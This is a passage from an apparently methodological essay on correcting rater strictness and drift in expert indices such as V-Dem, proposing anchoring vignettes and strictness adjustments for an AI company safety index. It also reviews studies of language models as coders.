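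The strictness model did badly when coders were all equally strict, probably because V-Dem's countries share few coders. If the only people who rate a country give it low grades, the model can attribute those grades to strict coders when the situation is actually bad. In a separate set of simulations, where every coder rated all years of every country they worked on, nearly all the methods, including the average, did equally well when threshold differences were small and reliability varied moderately.

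Marquardt and Pemstein (2021), in *Estimating latent traits from expert surveys*, repeated the comparison with data simulated under several methods' assumptions, to avoid favouring IRT. They also tested Aldrich-McKelvey scaling, which assumes that each coder shifts and stretches a common scale. When coders made small errors, the mean performed similarly to IRT and Aldrich-McKelvey models that clustered coders into groups. When the errors were large, the clustered models beat the mean. Models without clustering did poorly under most assumptions, and so did the median. Clustering therefore seems to matter more than the choice between IRT and Aldrich-McKelvey scaling.

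Both researchers helped to develop V-Dem's model, though they also reported the conditions in which models of its type performed worse than the alternatives. A more important limitation is that the simulated coders' standards varied around a correct average and stayed the same over time. The whole panel did not become stricter in any of the 21 conditions. The simulations are good evidence that the model can correct for differences between coders, but they don't test whether it can correct for coder drift.

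### What predicts a coder's reliability?

If organisers knew what makes coders reliable, they could recruit better ones. *What Makes Experts Reliable?* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2018) used six randomly chosen V-Dem questions to compare the model's estimates of coder reliability (*β*) with coders' backgrounds and habits.

Coders who reported more confidence were more reliable on five of the six questions, and those who varied their ratings more also tended to be more reliable. Basic knowledge was weakly associated with higher reliability. Coders who rated Sweden as undemocratic or North Korea as democratic were less reliable on four questions and slightly more reliable on the other two. Age, gender and type of employer made little consistent difference.

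These results measure agreement with other coders rather than accuracy. The model estimates a coder's reliability from how closely their ratings match other coders' ratings of the same cases, after adjusting for differences in thresholds. If most coders have missed something, a coder who noticed it will look unreliable. Confident coders may be better informed, but they may also have absorbed more of the conventional view of their country.

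An AI index could still use the knowledge check, which takes almost no effort. Reviewers could answer a few factual questions about the evidence file before grading, such as whether a company published a safety report for its latest model. A reviewer who gets several wrong probably hasn't read the file carefully.

### Why ratings alone cannot reveal a shared change in standards

Every probability in the formula depends on terms of the form (*τ* - *z*)/*σ*. From these probabilities alone, the model can't distinguish a change in the true value from an equal change in all the thresholds, because the distance between them stays the same.

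Suppose that in a later period every case gets worse by the same amount *d*, while all thresholds stay where they were. Each term becomes:

*(τ - (z - d)) / σ = (τ - z + d) / σ*

Now suppose instead that no case changes, but every coder raises every threshold by *d*:

*((τ + d) - z) / σ = (τ - z + d) / σ*

The two results are identical for every coder, case and grade, so any set of ratings from the later period is equally likely under a real decline and under a shared change in standards. The same holds for any mixture of the two, such as a real decline of *d*/4 and a rise in thresholds of 3*d*/4. More coders or cases would make the estimate of *d* more precise, but would not show how much of it is a real decline.

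Carla and David illustrate this, because each of David's thresholds is 0.5 higher than Carla's. If Carla raised her thresholds by 0.5, she would give the case at 0.3 the first, second, third or fourth grade with probabilities of 21%, 37%, 31% and 12%. The probabilities would be the same if she kept her thresholds and the case fell from 0.3 to -0.2.

V-Dem's model can produce an estimate because it keeps each coder's thresholds fixed over time. If all coders raised their thresholds by 0.5 in 2016 and nothing else changed, the model's estimate of democracy would fall by about 0.5 that year. The prior on the trait would also lower the estimate, since it follows the average grade, which falls when coders become stricter.

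V-Dem has a check that can detect when one coder's standards change but the others' do not. Since version 13 of the dataset, an algorithm has predicted each coder's newest ratings from their earlier thresholds and reliability and from other coders' ratings of the same cases. If one coder suddenly becomes stricter than the rest, their ratings will be lower than predicted. If all the coders become stricter together, the predicted ratings also fall, so the check does not detect the change.

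Assuming that countries change slowly doesn't solve the problem either, because coders' standards can also change slowly. V-Dem tried models that tie each year's estimate to the previous year's. These models raised Germany's estimates for the years of the Holocaust because its postwar scores were so high, even though every coder had put those years in the lowest category.

To tell a real change from a change in coders' standards, an organiser needs something that stayed the same in both periods. The most direct option is to have coders regrade a case that can't have changed, such as an invented country (an anchoring vignette) or an old file of evidence. If scores fall by 0.5 for the real cases and by 0.3 for the unchanged case, the real decline is about 0.2, provided that coders apply the same standards to both. Countable facts can also help, but only if their relationship to the trait being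 measured has stayed the same.

### Nine companies and seven reviewers

An AI index could in principle use V-Dem's model, but it would have very few ratings. The AI Safety Index's reviewers grade only six domains, so there are at most 378 grades, or 63 per domain. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) incorrectly describes them as grading 37 indicators.

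V-Dem fits its model to one question at a time. For one domain of the index, that would mean:

| Method | What 63 grades have to determine | Quantities | Grades per quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem's model with 13 grades, from A+ to F | 9 company values, 7 reliabilities, 84 thresholds | 100 | 0.6 |
| V-Dem's model with only A, B, C, D and F | 9 company values, 7 reliabilities, 28 thresholds | 44 | 1.4 |
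| Adjustment for strictness | 9 company values, 6 differences in strictness | 15 | 4.2 |
| Plain average | 9 company values | 9 | 7.0 |

V-Dem also has less data than its number of coders suggests. According to the 2017 draft, the average expert on political killings rated 15 separate periods, from which the model had to estimate four thresholds and a reliability. An AI reviewer would supply nine grades, from which the model would have to estimate 12 thresholds and a reliability.

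Much of the result would therefore depend on the priors. No company averaged above a B+ in any domain of the 2026 index, so reviewers probably gave few A grades, and the model's estimates of the highest thresholds would come almost entirely from its prior. The model would also have little data for clustering reviewers. V-Dem groups coders by country, but splitting seven reviewers into, say, technical and governance experts would leave three or four in each group.

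Nine companies are also too few to estimate each reviewer's reliability. If a reviewer's grades truly correlate at 0.7 with the trait, the correlation in a sample of nine companies could easily be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.93. A model that weights reviewers by such estimates would give some of them extra weight by chance. The prior would reduce this problem by pulling the estimates together, but the result would then be close to a plain average.

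An organiser who uses the full model should at least run it with several different priors. If a prior with a spread of 0.2 puts one company ahead and a prior with a spread of 0.5 puts another ahead, the grades don't determine the order, and the organiser should report a tie.

A simple adjustment for strictness is usually the better choice. It assumes that:

*grade = company's value + reviewer's leniency + error*

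If all seven reviewers grade all nine companies, this adjustment does not change the ranking, because a strict reviewer lowers every company's average equally. The adjustment becomes useful when reviewers grade different things. In the AI Safety Index, it affects comparisons between domains and between editions with different panels, as well as any company that a reviewer skips.

Take a reviewer whose grades average 0.6 points below those of colleagues for the same companies. Some of that gap is probably chance, so the organiser should correct for only part of it:

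*estimated strictness = observed gap × nv² / (nv² + s²)*

Here *n* is the number of companies graded, *v* is how much reviewers typically differ in strictness, and *s* is the typical error in one grade. If *v* and *s* are both 0.5 points, the factor for nine companies is 0.9, and the organiser adds 0.54 points to each of that reviewer's grades. With three companies, the factor is 0.75 and the correction is 0.45 points.

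This could help settle whether Existential Safety is really the weakest domain. In the earlier example, two of four reviewers were a full letter grade stricter than the others, which lowered a company's average in one domain from 2.0 to 1.5. If the strict pair had also graded nine companies alongside their colleagues in another domain, the organiser could add 0.9 points to each of the pair's grades. The average would rise to 1.95, and the apparent weakness would almost disappear.

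The adjustment assumes that a reviewer is equally strict on every topic, but a specialist in corporate governance may be harsher about governance than about technical safety, because specialists notice more faults in their own field. Comparing editions also requires that the continuing reviewers kept the same standards. If they all became stricter, the adjustment would bring the newcomers' scores into line with theirs and leave the drift uncorrected.

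Individual grades are confidential, so only the Future of Life Institute can make these corrections. It could, however, publish the adjusted scores beside the plain averages.

### Disagreement about values

V-Dem's model assumes that coders are right on average once it has adjusted for their different thresholds. It also assumes that each case has a single true value, so it has to treat any remaining disagreement as error. That is reasonable when a coder has overlooked a massacre, but less so when a coder has thought carefully about the question and understands it differently.

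One of V-Dem's coders recorded occasional political killings in Canada until the 1960s, while all the others recorded none since 1900. In their draft, Marquardt and Pemstein treat this as a sign that coders vary in reliability. This coder may have been less reliable, but could also have known of deaths that the others overlooked, or have had a broader idea of what makes a killing political. The ratings are the same in all three cases, so the model gives the coder less weight in each.

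Reviewers of AI companies probably disagree about values more often. Two members of a panel of seven might think that building military systems outweighs good safety research, while the other five care mainly about the research. The two would rank the companies differently from the majority, so the model would estimate a low *β* for them. If their *β* were a fifth of the others', their combined share of the weight would fall from 29% to 7% or less. The published score would appear to represent the whole panel, although the model had almost removed a minority opinion.

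Most V-Dem coders are men, so Marquardt and colleagues worried in their study of reliability that if women saw a trait differently, the model might penalise them for being in the minority even though their view was equally valid. They included a question on women's freedom of discussion because such a difference seemed most likely there. They found only small and inconsistent differences in reliability between men and women. This is reassuring about gender, but it doesn't show that the model treats coders with minority opinions fairly.

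A strictness adjustment is safer in this respect, because it corrects a reviewer's average without reducing their influence on the ranking. But like a plain average, it combines different values into one number.

Organisers can partly separate mistakes from differences in values by asking reviewers who disagree to exchange their evidence and grade again. Reviewers who had missed a fact will probably change their grades, while those who weigh the same facts differently have no reason to, though some may give in to the majority. If five reviewers still give a company a B and two still give it a D, the organiser should publish both grades with the reasons, because the average is close to a C+, which no reviewer gave.

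## Fixed reference cases that reveal changing standards

An anchoring vignette is a short description of an invented case that all coders rate on the same scale as the real cases. Because its text stays the same, an organiser can use it to detect a shared change in coders' standards. If coders give it a lower grade than they did two years ago, their standards have probably risen.

*Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) introduced the method for surveys of the public. It illustrates the problem with an example from the economist Amartya Sen. People in Kerala live longer than people elsewhere in India but report the most illness. People in Bihar, where lives are shorter and medical care is poor, report very little. Presumably people in Kerala are quicker to call themselves ill, so comparing the two states'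 answers would be very misleading.

### How the recoding works

In one survey, King and colleagues asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The answers ran from 1 (no say at all) to 5 (unlimited say). Respondents then answered the same question about five invented people who lack clean drinking water. Three of them are enough to explain the method:

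- Alison and her neighbours support an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and will probably win.
- Jane thinks it would be futile to vote for the opposition, because the government is certain to win.
- Moses can't vote, thinks nobody in the government cares, and suffers in silence.

The researchers then replace each person's rating of themselves with a code for where it falls among their ratings of the vignettes. The code is 1 if they put themselves below Moses, 2 if level with him, 3 if between Moses and Jane, and so on up to 7 if above Alison. With *J* vignettes, the codes run from 1 to 2*J* + 1. Here are two invented respondents:

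| | Moses | Jane | Alison | Own say | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Tom | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Tom rates himself higher than Rosa rates herself, but he thinks he has only as much say as Moses, while Rosa thinks she has as much as Jane. Ties between reference cases make the code less precise. If Tom had given both Moses and Jane a 3, his code could be anything from 2 to 4.

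The recoding reversed the result of the real survey. In the raw answers, the 551 Mexicans reported less say than the 430 Chinese respondents, although Mexicans had recently voted out their ruling party in a free election. After recoding, the Mexicans ranked higher, and 40% of the Chinese respondents had rated their own say below Moses's.

*Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses* (King and Wand, 2006) later introduced ways to evaluate vignettes and choose the most informative ones, which also makes surveys cheaper.

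### Two assumptions, and how well they hold

The method depends on two assumptions. The first is response consistency, meaning that people judge vignettes by the same standards as real cases. It would fail in an AI index if reviewers were harsh on invented companies but went easy on real ones where they have friends. The second is vignette equivalence, meaning that everyone understands a vignette in the same way, apart from random error. It would fail in the survey above if some people thought of influence through elections and others of influence through personal connections. *Credible Comparisons Using Interpersonally Incomparable Data* (Wand 2013) points out that vignettes replace the assumption that everyone uses a scale alike with new assumptions. To measure drift, an organiser needs both assumptions to hold over time as well as between people.

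The corrected answers for China and Mexico fit what was already known about the two countries, which is encouraging. But this is only one comparison, and the right answer was fairly obvious.

Experts on political parties have provided a larger test. The Chapel Hill Expert Survey asks political scientists to place parties on an economic scale from 0 (extreme left) to 10 (extreme right). *Anchoring the Experts* used vignettes in the 2010 survey and found only limited differences between experts from different countries. *A Global Scale of Economic Left-Right Party Positions* (de la Cerda, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 48 countries in Europe, the Americas, Australia and Israel. Experts placed three invented parties: one that wants steeply progressive taxes and a strong role for government, one that wants small government, and one that advocates welfare policies within a market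 economy. Of the 682 experts who rated any of them, only 8 put them in the wrong order. Correcting the real parties' scores for differences between experts changed them little overall (the correlation between raw and corrected scores was 0.992).

However, North American experts placed the centre party considerably further left than the others did. They may use the scale differently, in which case the correction works as intended. Or "welfare policies" may suggest more radical policies in the United States than in Denmark, in which case vignette equivalence fails and the correction adds error. The placements would look the same either way. Agreement on the order of the parties doesn't show which explanation is right, because experts can agree that one party is to the left of another and still picture quite different parties.

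Evidence from V-Dem's own vignettes is less reassuring. *A Pilot Study using Anchoring Vignettes and the Rasch Probabilistic Model* (Vieira, 2024) examined 14 of them, which describe the lowest and highest levels on seven questions about public debate and policy. It tested whether experts graded each vignette as V-Dem had intended, and concluded that some need revision. The difficulty of some vignettes varied with the expert's continent, and some responses seemed to depend on more than the quality in question. This is a small pilot study of one survey, and experts on different continents may simply have different thresholds for some questions, which is what vignettes are supposed to reveal. But it shows that organisers should test their vignettes rather than assume that all experts read them the same way.

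A more direct test uses outside facts. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to the method, gives the example of comparing people's reports of whether they voted with public records. *Validating the use of vignettes for subjective threshold scales* (van Soest, Delaney and colleagues, 2007) develops a framework for using objective measurements to check vignette corrections. An AI index could check its grades for outside testing against countable facts, such as whether testers could publish freely. If the correction works, the corrected grades should match those facts more closely than the raw grades do.

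Reviewers should grade the vignettes and the companies separately. Asking them which vignette a company most resembles would save time, but *Improving Anchoring Vignettes* found that combining the two ratings in this way produces inconsistent and less informative answers. King and colleagues had also tried it and found that it worked less well, partly because people struggled to keep all the vignettes in mind at once.

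### How V-Dem connects its coders

V-Dem introduced vignettes in its 2015/2016 update, when it presented 116 of them, covering 31 questions, to 599 experts from 94 countries. In the next update, it presented 224 vignettes, covering 66 questions, to 1,400 experts. According to Coppedge and colleagues, V-Dem has since had vignettes for essentially every question its experts answer.

The vignettes don't mention any country or year. V-Dem tries to place each one near the boundary between two grades, because such cases reveal the most about a coder's thresholds. Strict and lenient coders will probably both give the top grade to a perfectly free country, but they often disagree about a borderline case.

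Rating vignettes is optional. Experts who agree get vignettes for a random subset, typically 20%, of the questions they have answered. Pemstein and colleagues report that often close to 80% of returning experts take part. After each update, V-Dem looks for vignettes that experts rank inconsistently and writes new ones for those questions. In 2018 it replaced around 20% of the worst-performing vignettes.

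V-Dem also uses real countries to link its coders' ratings. Some 600 bridge coders, about 12% of its experts, rate an average of 2.5 countries each over long periods. At first V-Dem encouraged them to pick countries with very different histories, which showed how each expert used the whole scale. It now asks them to rate countries that few other bridge coders have covered.

Another 350 experts did lateral coding, which means rating several additional countries at a single date, usually 1 January 2012. This unexpectedly caused false changes in countries' scores. Suppose five regular coders give a country a 3 every year, and two lateral coders give it a 2 for 2012 only. The average is 3.0 in 2011, 2.7 in 2012 and 3.0 in 2013, so the country seems to get worse for a year and then recover. An AI index could cause the same false dip by inviting two strict guest reviewers for a single edition.

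V-Dem now treats lateral coding as vignette data. It copies all the ratings for that country and year into a separate case, which the model uses only to compare coders' thresholds and reliability. The country's own score comes only from its regular coders. Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that this counts the regular coders' ratings for that year twice, and that the score for 2012 would in principle be more accurate if it included the lateral coders. V-Dem accepts these drawbacks so that coders who rate the country for only one year don't distort its trend.

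V-Dem uses all of these methods to compare coders with one another, not to detect shared drift. It could look for shared drift by comparing experts' 2016 ratings of the vignettes with their ratings of the same vignettes now. That comparison couldn't explain the start of the reported decline, though, because the global average peaked in 2012, before V-Dem had any vignettes.

### New coders with different reference points

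V-Dem's experience shows how replacing coders can change scores. Almost all first-wave coders rated their country from 1900 to 2012. Some declined to rate later years, and V-Dem replaced them with people who typically started at 2005. Someone who has just rated 1900 may be more impressed by the same country in 2010 than someone who has only thought about recent decades.

V-Dem found strong evidence of this effect in its historical data. For years before 1900, it generally relies on one expert per country. That expert also rates 1900 to 1920 so that V-Dem can compare the ratings with those of modern coders, which Coppedge and colleagues call overlap coding. Many of the historical experts rated those years higher than modern coders did. Pemstein and colleagues think this is probably because most countries were less democratic before 1900, so the early twentieth century looked good by comparison.

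Suppose a country's original coders gave it an average of 2.6 and newer coders gave it 2.2 for the same years. If newer coders replace three of the five originals, the plain average falls from 2.6 to 2.36, although nothing in the country has changed.

V-Dem corrects for this gap with an offset, which is 0.4 here, so a new coder's 2 counts as a 2.4 when V-Dem calculates the model's starting assumption for the country. The adjusted rating can't go beyond the ends of the scale. V-Dem uses the same method for historical experts.

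The offset makes scores from different coders more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. It treats the original coders' standards as the reference, so if those coders were too lenient, it makes the newcomers' scores equally lenient. It also assumes that the gap between the groups stays the same after the years in which V-Dem measured it.

Starting with version 10 of the dataset, released in 2020, V-Dem uses a different solution for new recruits, who also rate 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000. This makes them think about the country's whole modern history without coding all of it. V-Dem doesn't use these extra ratings in the country's score. In the years that both recruits and original coders rated, these recruits' ratings are closer to the original coders' than earlier recruits' were, so V-Dem doesn't apply the offset to them. This is promising, but V-Dem didn't assign the extra years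 at random, and it began recruiting through open calls at around the same time, so the newer recruits may differ in other ways.

It is a little worrying that the first wave of coding ended in 2012, the year V-Dem's global average peaked. But turnover among coders probably doesn't fully explain the decline. In their survey of V-Dem's coders, Marquardt and colleagues found that individual coders' ratings had fallen slightly on average between 2012 and 2023, which turnover can't explain. V-Dem also publishes its coders' individual ratings, so researchers can calculate the trend using only those who rated both periods.

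The organiser of an AI index could ask new reviewers to grade two or three evidence files from earlier editions before starting on the current one. This would give the new reviewers the same reference points as the continuing reviewers and show the organiser how strictly the new reviewers grade by comparison.

### Three vignettes for an AI index

An AI index could use vignettes for the question of how independently a company's model was tested before release. Each would start with the same sentence: "The company is about to release a model that helps programmers write code, but can't find unknown software flaws without an expert's guidance." The rest would differ:

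- **Larkfield:** The company's product team tested the model for three weeks. The head of the team decided which results to show to management, and nobody outside the company saw any of them.
- **Dunmore:** An outside laboratory tested the model for three weeks. The company paid the laboratory and chose the tests, and the laboratory needed the company's permission to publish its findings.
- **Ashby:** An outside laboratory tested the model for three weeks. A public body chose and paid the laboratory, which designed its own tests and was free to publish its findings.

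Testing lasts three weeks in every case, so that reviewers grade its independence and not its length. The vignettes could still fail if reviewers understand them differently. A reviewer who distrusts governments might consider Ashby's testing less independent than Dunmore's, because a public body chose the laboratory. De la Cerda and colleagues could exclude the few experts who put vignettes in the wrong order, but a panel of seven can't spare anyone. The organiser should try out the vignettes on other people first and rewrite any that those people interpret in different ways.

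Suppose that seven reviewers grade the vignettes and a real company in two editions, using the AI Safety Index's numerical scale. These are their average grades:

| | First edition | Second edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield | 1.0 | 0.7 | -0.3 |
| Dunmore | 2.2 | 1.9 | -0.3 |
| Ashby | 3.4 | 3.1 | -0.3 |
| Real company | 2.5 | 2.0 | -0.5 |

The vignettes haven't changed, so the reviewers seem to have become about 0.3 points stricter. That leaves a fall of 0.2 points for the real company.

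The simple recoding would miss this remaining fall, because the company lies between Dunmore and Ashby in both editions. King and colleagues give a more precise formula for the case where reviewers may shift or stretch the scale but don't make random errors. Applied to these vignettes, it is:

*company's position = (company's grade - Larkfield's grade) / (Ashby's grade - Larkfield's grade)*

The position is 0 for a company as good as Larkfield and 1 for one as good as Ashby. The real company falls from 0.63 to 0.54, which is equivalent to a fall from 2.5 to 2.3 on the first edition's scale. The formula would also work if reviewers had started to spread their grades further apart. Dunmore serves as a check, because if its position had changed a lot, reviewers would have changed their standards unevenly and the formula would be less reliable.

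The same grades can be used to separate drift from panel turnover. Suppose six of the reviewers stayed and lowered their vignette grades by 0.2, while the seventh was replaced by someone whose grades were 0.9 lower. The average grade falls by (6 × 0.2 + 0.9) / 7, or 0.3. About 0.17 of that is from the continuing reviewers becoming stricter, and 0.13 is from replacing one person.

Seven reviewers can't measure small drift with three vignettes. If a single grade typically has a random error of 0.4, the average change across the vignettes has a typical error of about 0.12. A shift of 0.3 is therefore probably real, but a shift of 0.1 could easily be chance. Using three vignettes in each of six domains would reduce the error to about 0.05, provided that standards changed equally in all of them.

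If the shift is small, the organiser could publish the vignette grades without correcting anything. The grades would be useful even to readers who doubt the assumptions behind the correction. Lin and Lee (2023), in *Anchoring Vignettes as a Diagnostic Tool for Cross-National (in)Comparability of Survey Measures*, similarly use vignettes to diagnose how comparable voters' left-right self-placements are across countries.

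### When a stricter standard is right

The remaining 0.2 fall in the real company's grade may be due to less independent testing or a more dangerous new model. A more dangerous model would justify a lower grade if the index measures practice relative to danger.

An organiser can separate the two by writing a second version of each vignette. The testing stays the same, but the first sentence now describes a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. In the second edition, reviewers grade both versions:

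| Average grade for the three vignettes | First edition | Second edition |
|---|---|---|
| With the original model | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| With the more dangerous model | not used | 1.5 |

Reviewers have become 0.3 points stricter about the original model, which can't be a response to greater danger because the model hasn't changed. They also grade the same testing 0.4 points lower for the more dangerous model, and this difference measures how much more they expect from a company that releases such a model.

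The organiser can now publish two scores beside the raw grade. The capability-adjusted score adds back only the 0.3 points of drift, so it measures whether the company's testing is good enough for the model it released. The fixed-standard score adds back the full 0.7 points, so it measures how good the same testing would have been for the original model.

| Real company | First edition | Second edition | Change |
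|---|---|---|---|
| Raw grade | 2.5 | 2.0 | -0.5 |
| Capability-adjusted score | 2.5 | 2.3 | -0.2 |
| Fixed-standard score | 2.5 | 2.7 | +0.2 |

The company's testing became more independent, but not by enough to keep up with its models' growing capabilities. A reader who saw only the raw grade would probably conclude that the testing had become much worse. The fixed-standard score is better for judging whether a company responds to criticism, but if published alone it could show years of steady progress while the danger grew faster. The capability-adjusted score is better for judging whether the public should worry. Without the fixed-standard score beside it, though, every company could appear to be cutting back on safety when all of them were doing more.

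This calculation depends on the organiser's judgment, which companies will dispute. Their models differ in how dangerous they are, so the organiser would need vignettes for two or three levels of capability and would have to decide which level fits each company. The calculation also assumes that reviewers give a model's danger as much weight when grading real companies as when grading invented ones. If they give it less weight for real companies, the fixed-standard score will be too high.

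Even the 0.3 points that look like drift may be justified. Suppose that between the two editions, reviewers learned that laboratories whose customers choose the tests had missed serious flaws in several older models. They would be right to lower Dunmore's grade, although nothing in the vignette had changed. Vignettes can show that standards rose, but not whether the rise was justified. The organiser should therefore ask reviewers to explain any large change in their vignette grades, but only after they finish grading, so that their old grades don't influence the new ones. If the grades changed because reviewers learned something, the organiser could publish the new standard with the reason for it and regrade the earlier edition by that standard.

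### Recognisable, remembered and outdated vignettes

V-Dem covers about 180 countries, so it can describe an invented country without most experts thinking of a real one. The AI Safety Index covers nine companies, and its reviewers know them well. A vignette about a company that weakened its promise to pause would make them all think of Anthropic, and they might grade Anthropic's reputation instead of the text. Organisers can reduce this problem by combining features of several companies. They can also ask reviewers afterwards whether they thought of a real company, and drop any vignette for which most of them name the same company.

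Reviewers may also remember their earlier grades. The last two editions of the AI Safety Index came out about seven months apart, and a reviewer who remembers giving Dunmore a C may give it another C to be consistent. The vignette grades would then show no drift even if the reviewer had become stricter about real companies.

One solution is to write several versions of each vignette with different names and minor details, and have people outside the panel check that the versions deserve the same grade. Another is to copy V-Dem and give each reviewer a random subset, so that nobody sees the same vignette every time. But with only seven reviewers, each vignette would then get very few grades.

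Instead of vignettes, reviewers can regrade real evidence files from earlier editions, which is a form of overlap scoring. A real file contains far more detail than a vignette, so reviewers are more likely to treat it as they treat current files. But regrading is open to hindsight bias, since a reviewer who regrades xAI's 2025 file knows that the company later stopped answering the survey. Vignettes avoid this because an invented company has no later history. An organiser with enough time should use both methods, and be more confident that standards have drifted if both show it. A language model could also regrade old files, although its standards would need checking too.

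Vignettes also become outdated. Three weeks of testing may seem normal now and careless in two years, and an "outside laboratory" may come to mean something different if governments start to license testers. Reviewers might then give lower grades because they read the text differently, not because they have become stricter. It helps to describe concrete arrangements and avoid phrases like "industry best practice", whose meaning changes with the industry.

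When a vignette must be replaced, the organiser should use it alongside its replacement for one edition. Suppose reviewers give the old vignette 1.9 and the new one 2.1 in that edition. If they give the new one 2.0 in the next edition, standards have probably risen by another 0.1, which the organiser can add to the drift measured with the old vignette. But each replacement adds some random error, so a comparison across ten editions with five replacements would be much less certain than one between two editions that used the same text. At least one vignette for each question should therefore stay in use for as long as reviewers understand it in the same way.

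## Replacing experts with research assistants, crowds or language models

Experts are expensive and hard to recruit, and each edition of an index may have a different panel. With cheaper graders, an organiser could grade many more files, including those from past editions.

Whether a substitute for experts works depends mostly on the task. *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* (Weidmann, Faulborn and García, 2025) sorts coding tasks by whether the coder is given the material to judge and by how much interpretation the answer requires.

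| | Little interpretation | Much interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Coder gets the material | Finding the time and place of a protest in a news report | Deciding how a social media post frames an issue |
| Coder has to find or know the material | Checking whether a statement is true | Rating a country on many V-Dem indicators |

Rating democracy is difficult because raters have to both find evidence and interpret it. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index have a somewhat easier task because they get an evidence file, but they still have to interpret the evidence.

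### Research assistants and crowd workers

Crowd workers, who do small tasks online for pay, can match experts at placing party manifestos on a political scale, a task that only requires understanding one sentence at a time. But according to Weidmann and colleagues, *Experts, Coders and Crowds* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2024) found that crowd workers could replace experts only on the simplest tasks.

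Even on a simple task, the results depend on how the organiser handles disagreement. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, reuse a 2023 study in which two trained research assistants decided whether tweets were about content moderation. The assistants agreed on 94% of the tweets. Crowd workers matched the assistants' agreed answer only 71% of the time, but the study counted a tweet as wrong whenever its two crowd workers disagreed, which happened for about a fifth of them. When the two workers agreed, they matched the assistants' answer roughly 90% of the time. An AI index could have two crowd workers code each countable fact and a research assistant settle their disagreements, but this wouldn't work for judging the credibility of a safety plan, which depends on knowledge that isn't in the file.

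Language models already do better than hired coders on some reading tasks. *LLMs outperform outsourced human coders on complex textual analysis*, by Bermejo, Gago and colleagues, found that the models reproduced experts' annotations of Spanish news articles more accurately than the coders did. On the tweets, ChatGPT scored about as well as the crowd in 2023, and GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, scored 91% in 2026.

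### Language models as democracy coders

Weidmann and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.1 70B on the hardest kind of task by asking each model to score 171 countries in 2023 on 53 of the V-Dem indicators that rely on expert judgment. The prompts briefly introduced the model as an assistant who evaluates political systems, then gave V-Dem's own questions and answer options. They contained no examples and no information about the country, so the answers had to come from the models' training. The exercise cost less than €150, while human coders would probably have cost tens of thousands of euros.

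For each country, the researchers correlated each model's 53 scores with V-Dem's. The correlation averaged 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for Llama, so the models could roughly tell a country's stronger institutions from its weaker ones. But because some indicators get higher scores than others almost everywhere, a grader who gave every country the world average on each indicator would probably get a positive correlation too.

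Each model's scores also tended to differ from V-Dem's in one direction, a tendency the researchers call an attitude. GPT-4o's scores were 0.28 of a grade lower than V-Dem's on average, and lower in about 80% of countries. Llama's were 0.50 of a grade higher on average, and higher in 97% of countries. Both models' scores were close to V-Dem's where its coders agreed with one another, and further away where the coders disagreed.

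A gap between a model's grades and V-Dem's may reflect errors by V-Dem's coders. If they are too pessimistic, as Little and Meng suspect, a model that grades more favorably could be closer to the truth. But the two models were almost 0.8 of a grade apart on the same countries, so at least one was far off or used the grades differently. Averaging their grades reduced the gap with V-Dem to about 0.1 because one model happened to grade more favorably than V-Dem and the other less favorably, which nobody could have known without experts' scores for comparison.

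Denney and DiGiuseppe repeated the test in September 2026 with GPT-6 Luna, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, and JEV, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of text. They also recalculated the results for the older models, which slightly lowered GPT-4o's correlation.

| Model | Average correlation with V-Dem | Average difference (grades) | Same grade as V-Dem | Same grade where V-Dem's had changed since 2022 |
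|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.50 | +0.50 | 46% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | -0.28 | 49% | 36% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.59 | -0.17 | 51% | 35% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.63 | -0.09 | 52% | 38% |
| JEV | 0.68 | -0.16 | 54% | 36% |

The newer models have weaker attitudes, but they don't match the experts much better. Luna is a mid-tier model and Qwen is a small one, and both ran with reasoning turned off, so the strongest models of 2026 might do better. But V-Dem published its 2023 scores before the newer models were trained, so some of their agreement with the experts may come from recalling those scores.

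The last column matters most for an index that tracks change. V-Dem's grades differed between 2022 and 2023 in only 877 of 9,041 cases. Someone who copied the 2022 grades would match 90% of the 2023 grades, far more than any of the models did, but would miss every change. The small number of changes also weakens a precaution in the original study. Weidmann and colleagues used grades that V-Dem released after GPT-4o's and Llama's training data ended, but most of those grades were the same as the previous year's, which the training data may have included. Still, the models matched only about half of the grades, so they can't have been reproducing V-Dem's data from memory.

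Luna gave its chosen grades an average probability of 91%, but only 52% of them matched V-Dem's. JEV's probabilities were much closer to its rate of agreement with V-Dem. Averaging the possible grades, weighted by these probabilities, instead of taking the most likely one raised JEV's correlation with V-Dem from 0.68 to 0.75.

### Grading from a file

Models do better when they have a text to work from. In another of Denney and DiGiuseppe's tests, Luna rated each sentence of 18 British party manifestos. The averages correlated with experts' placements at 0.98 on economic policy and 0.95 on social policy. *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding* (American Journal of Political Science, 2026) reports similarly encouraging results from models that summarised whole manifestos and then scored them. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code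 Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026), the best models agreed with two experts' codes for interview transcripts 87% to 93% of the time. These tests are easier than grading a company, because a manifesto's score averages about a thousand sentences, which removes most of the random error, and the transcripts came with a detailed codebook.

Questions that require judgment can remain difficult even when raters have the text in front of them. In *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), Caban and three models from different companies coded 55 papers on the evaluation of AI agents. They agreed closely on whether a paper reported any chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But the share of papers judged not to use a suitable measure ranged from 61% to 84%, depending on the rater.

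### What a frozen model offers

An organiser can use a frozen language model, one that nobody updates, to grade the evidence files from every past edition in one run under one rubric. This removes panel turnover and changes in standards between editions. The model can also grade every company in every domain, which the AI Safety Index's reviewers don't do.

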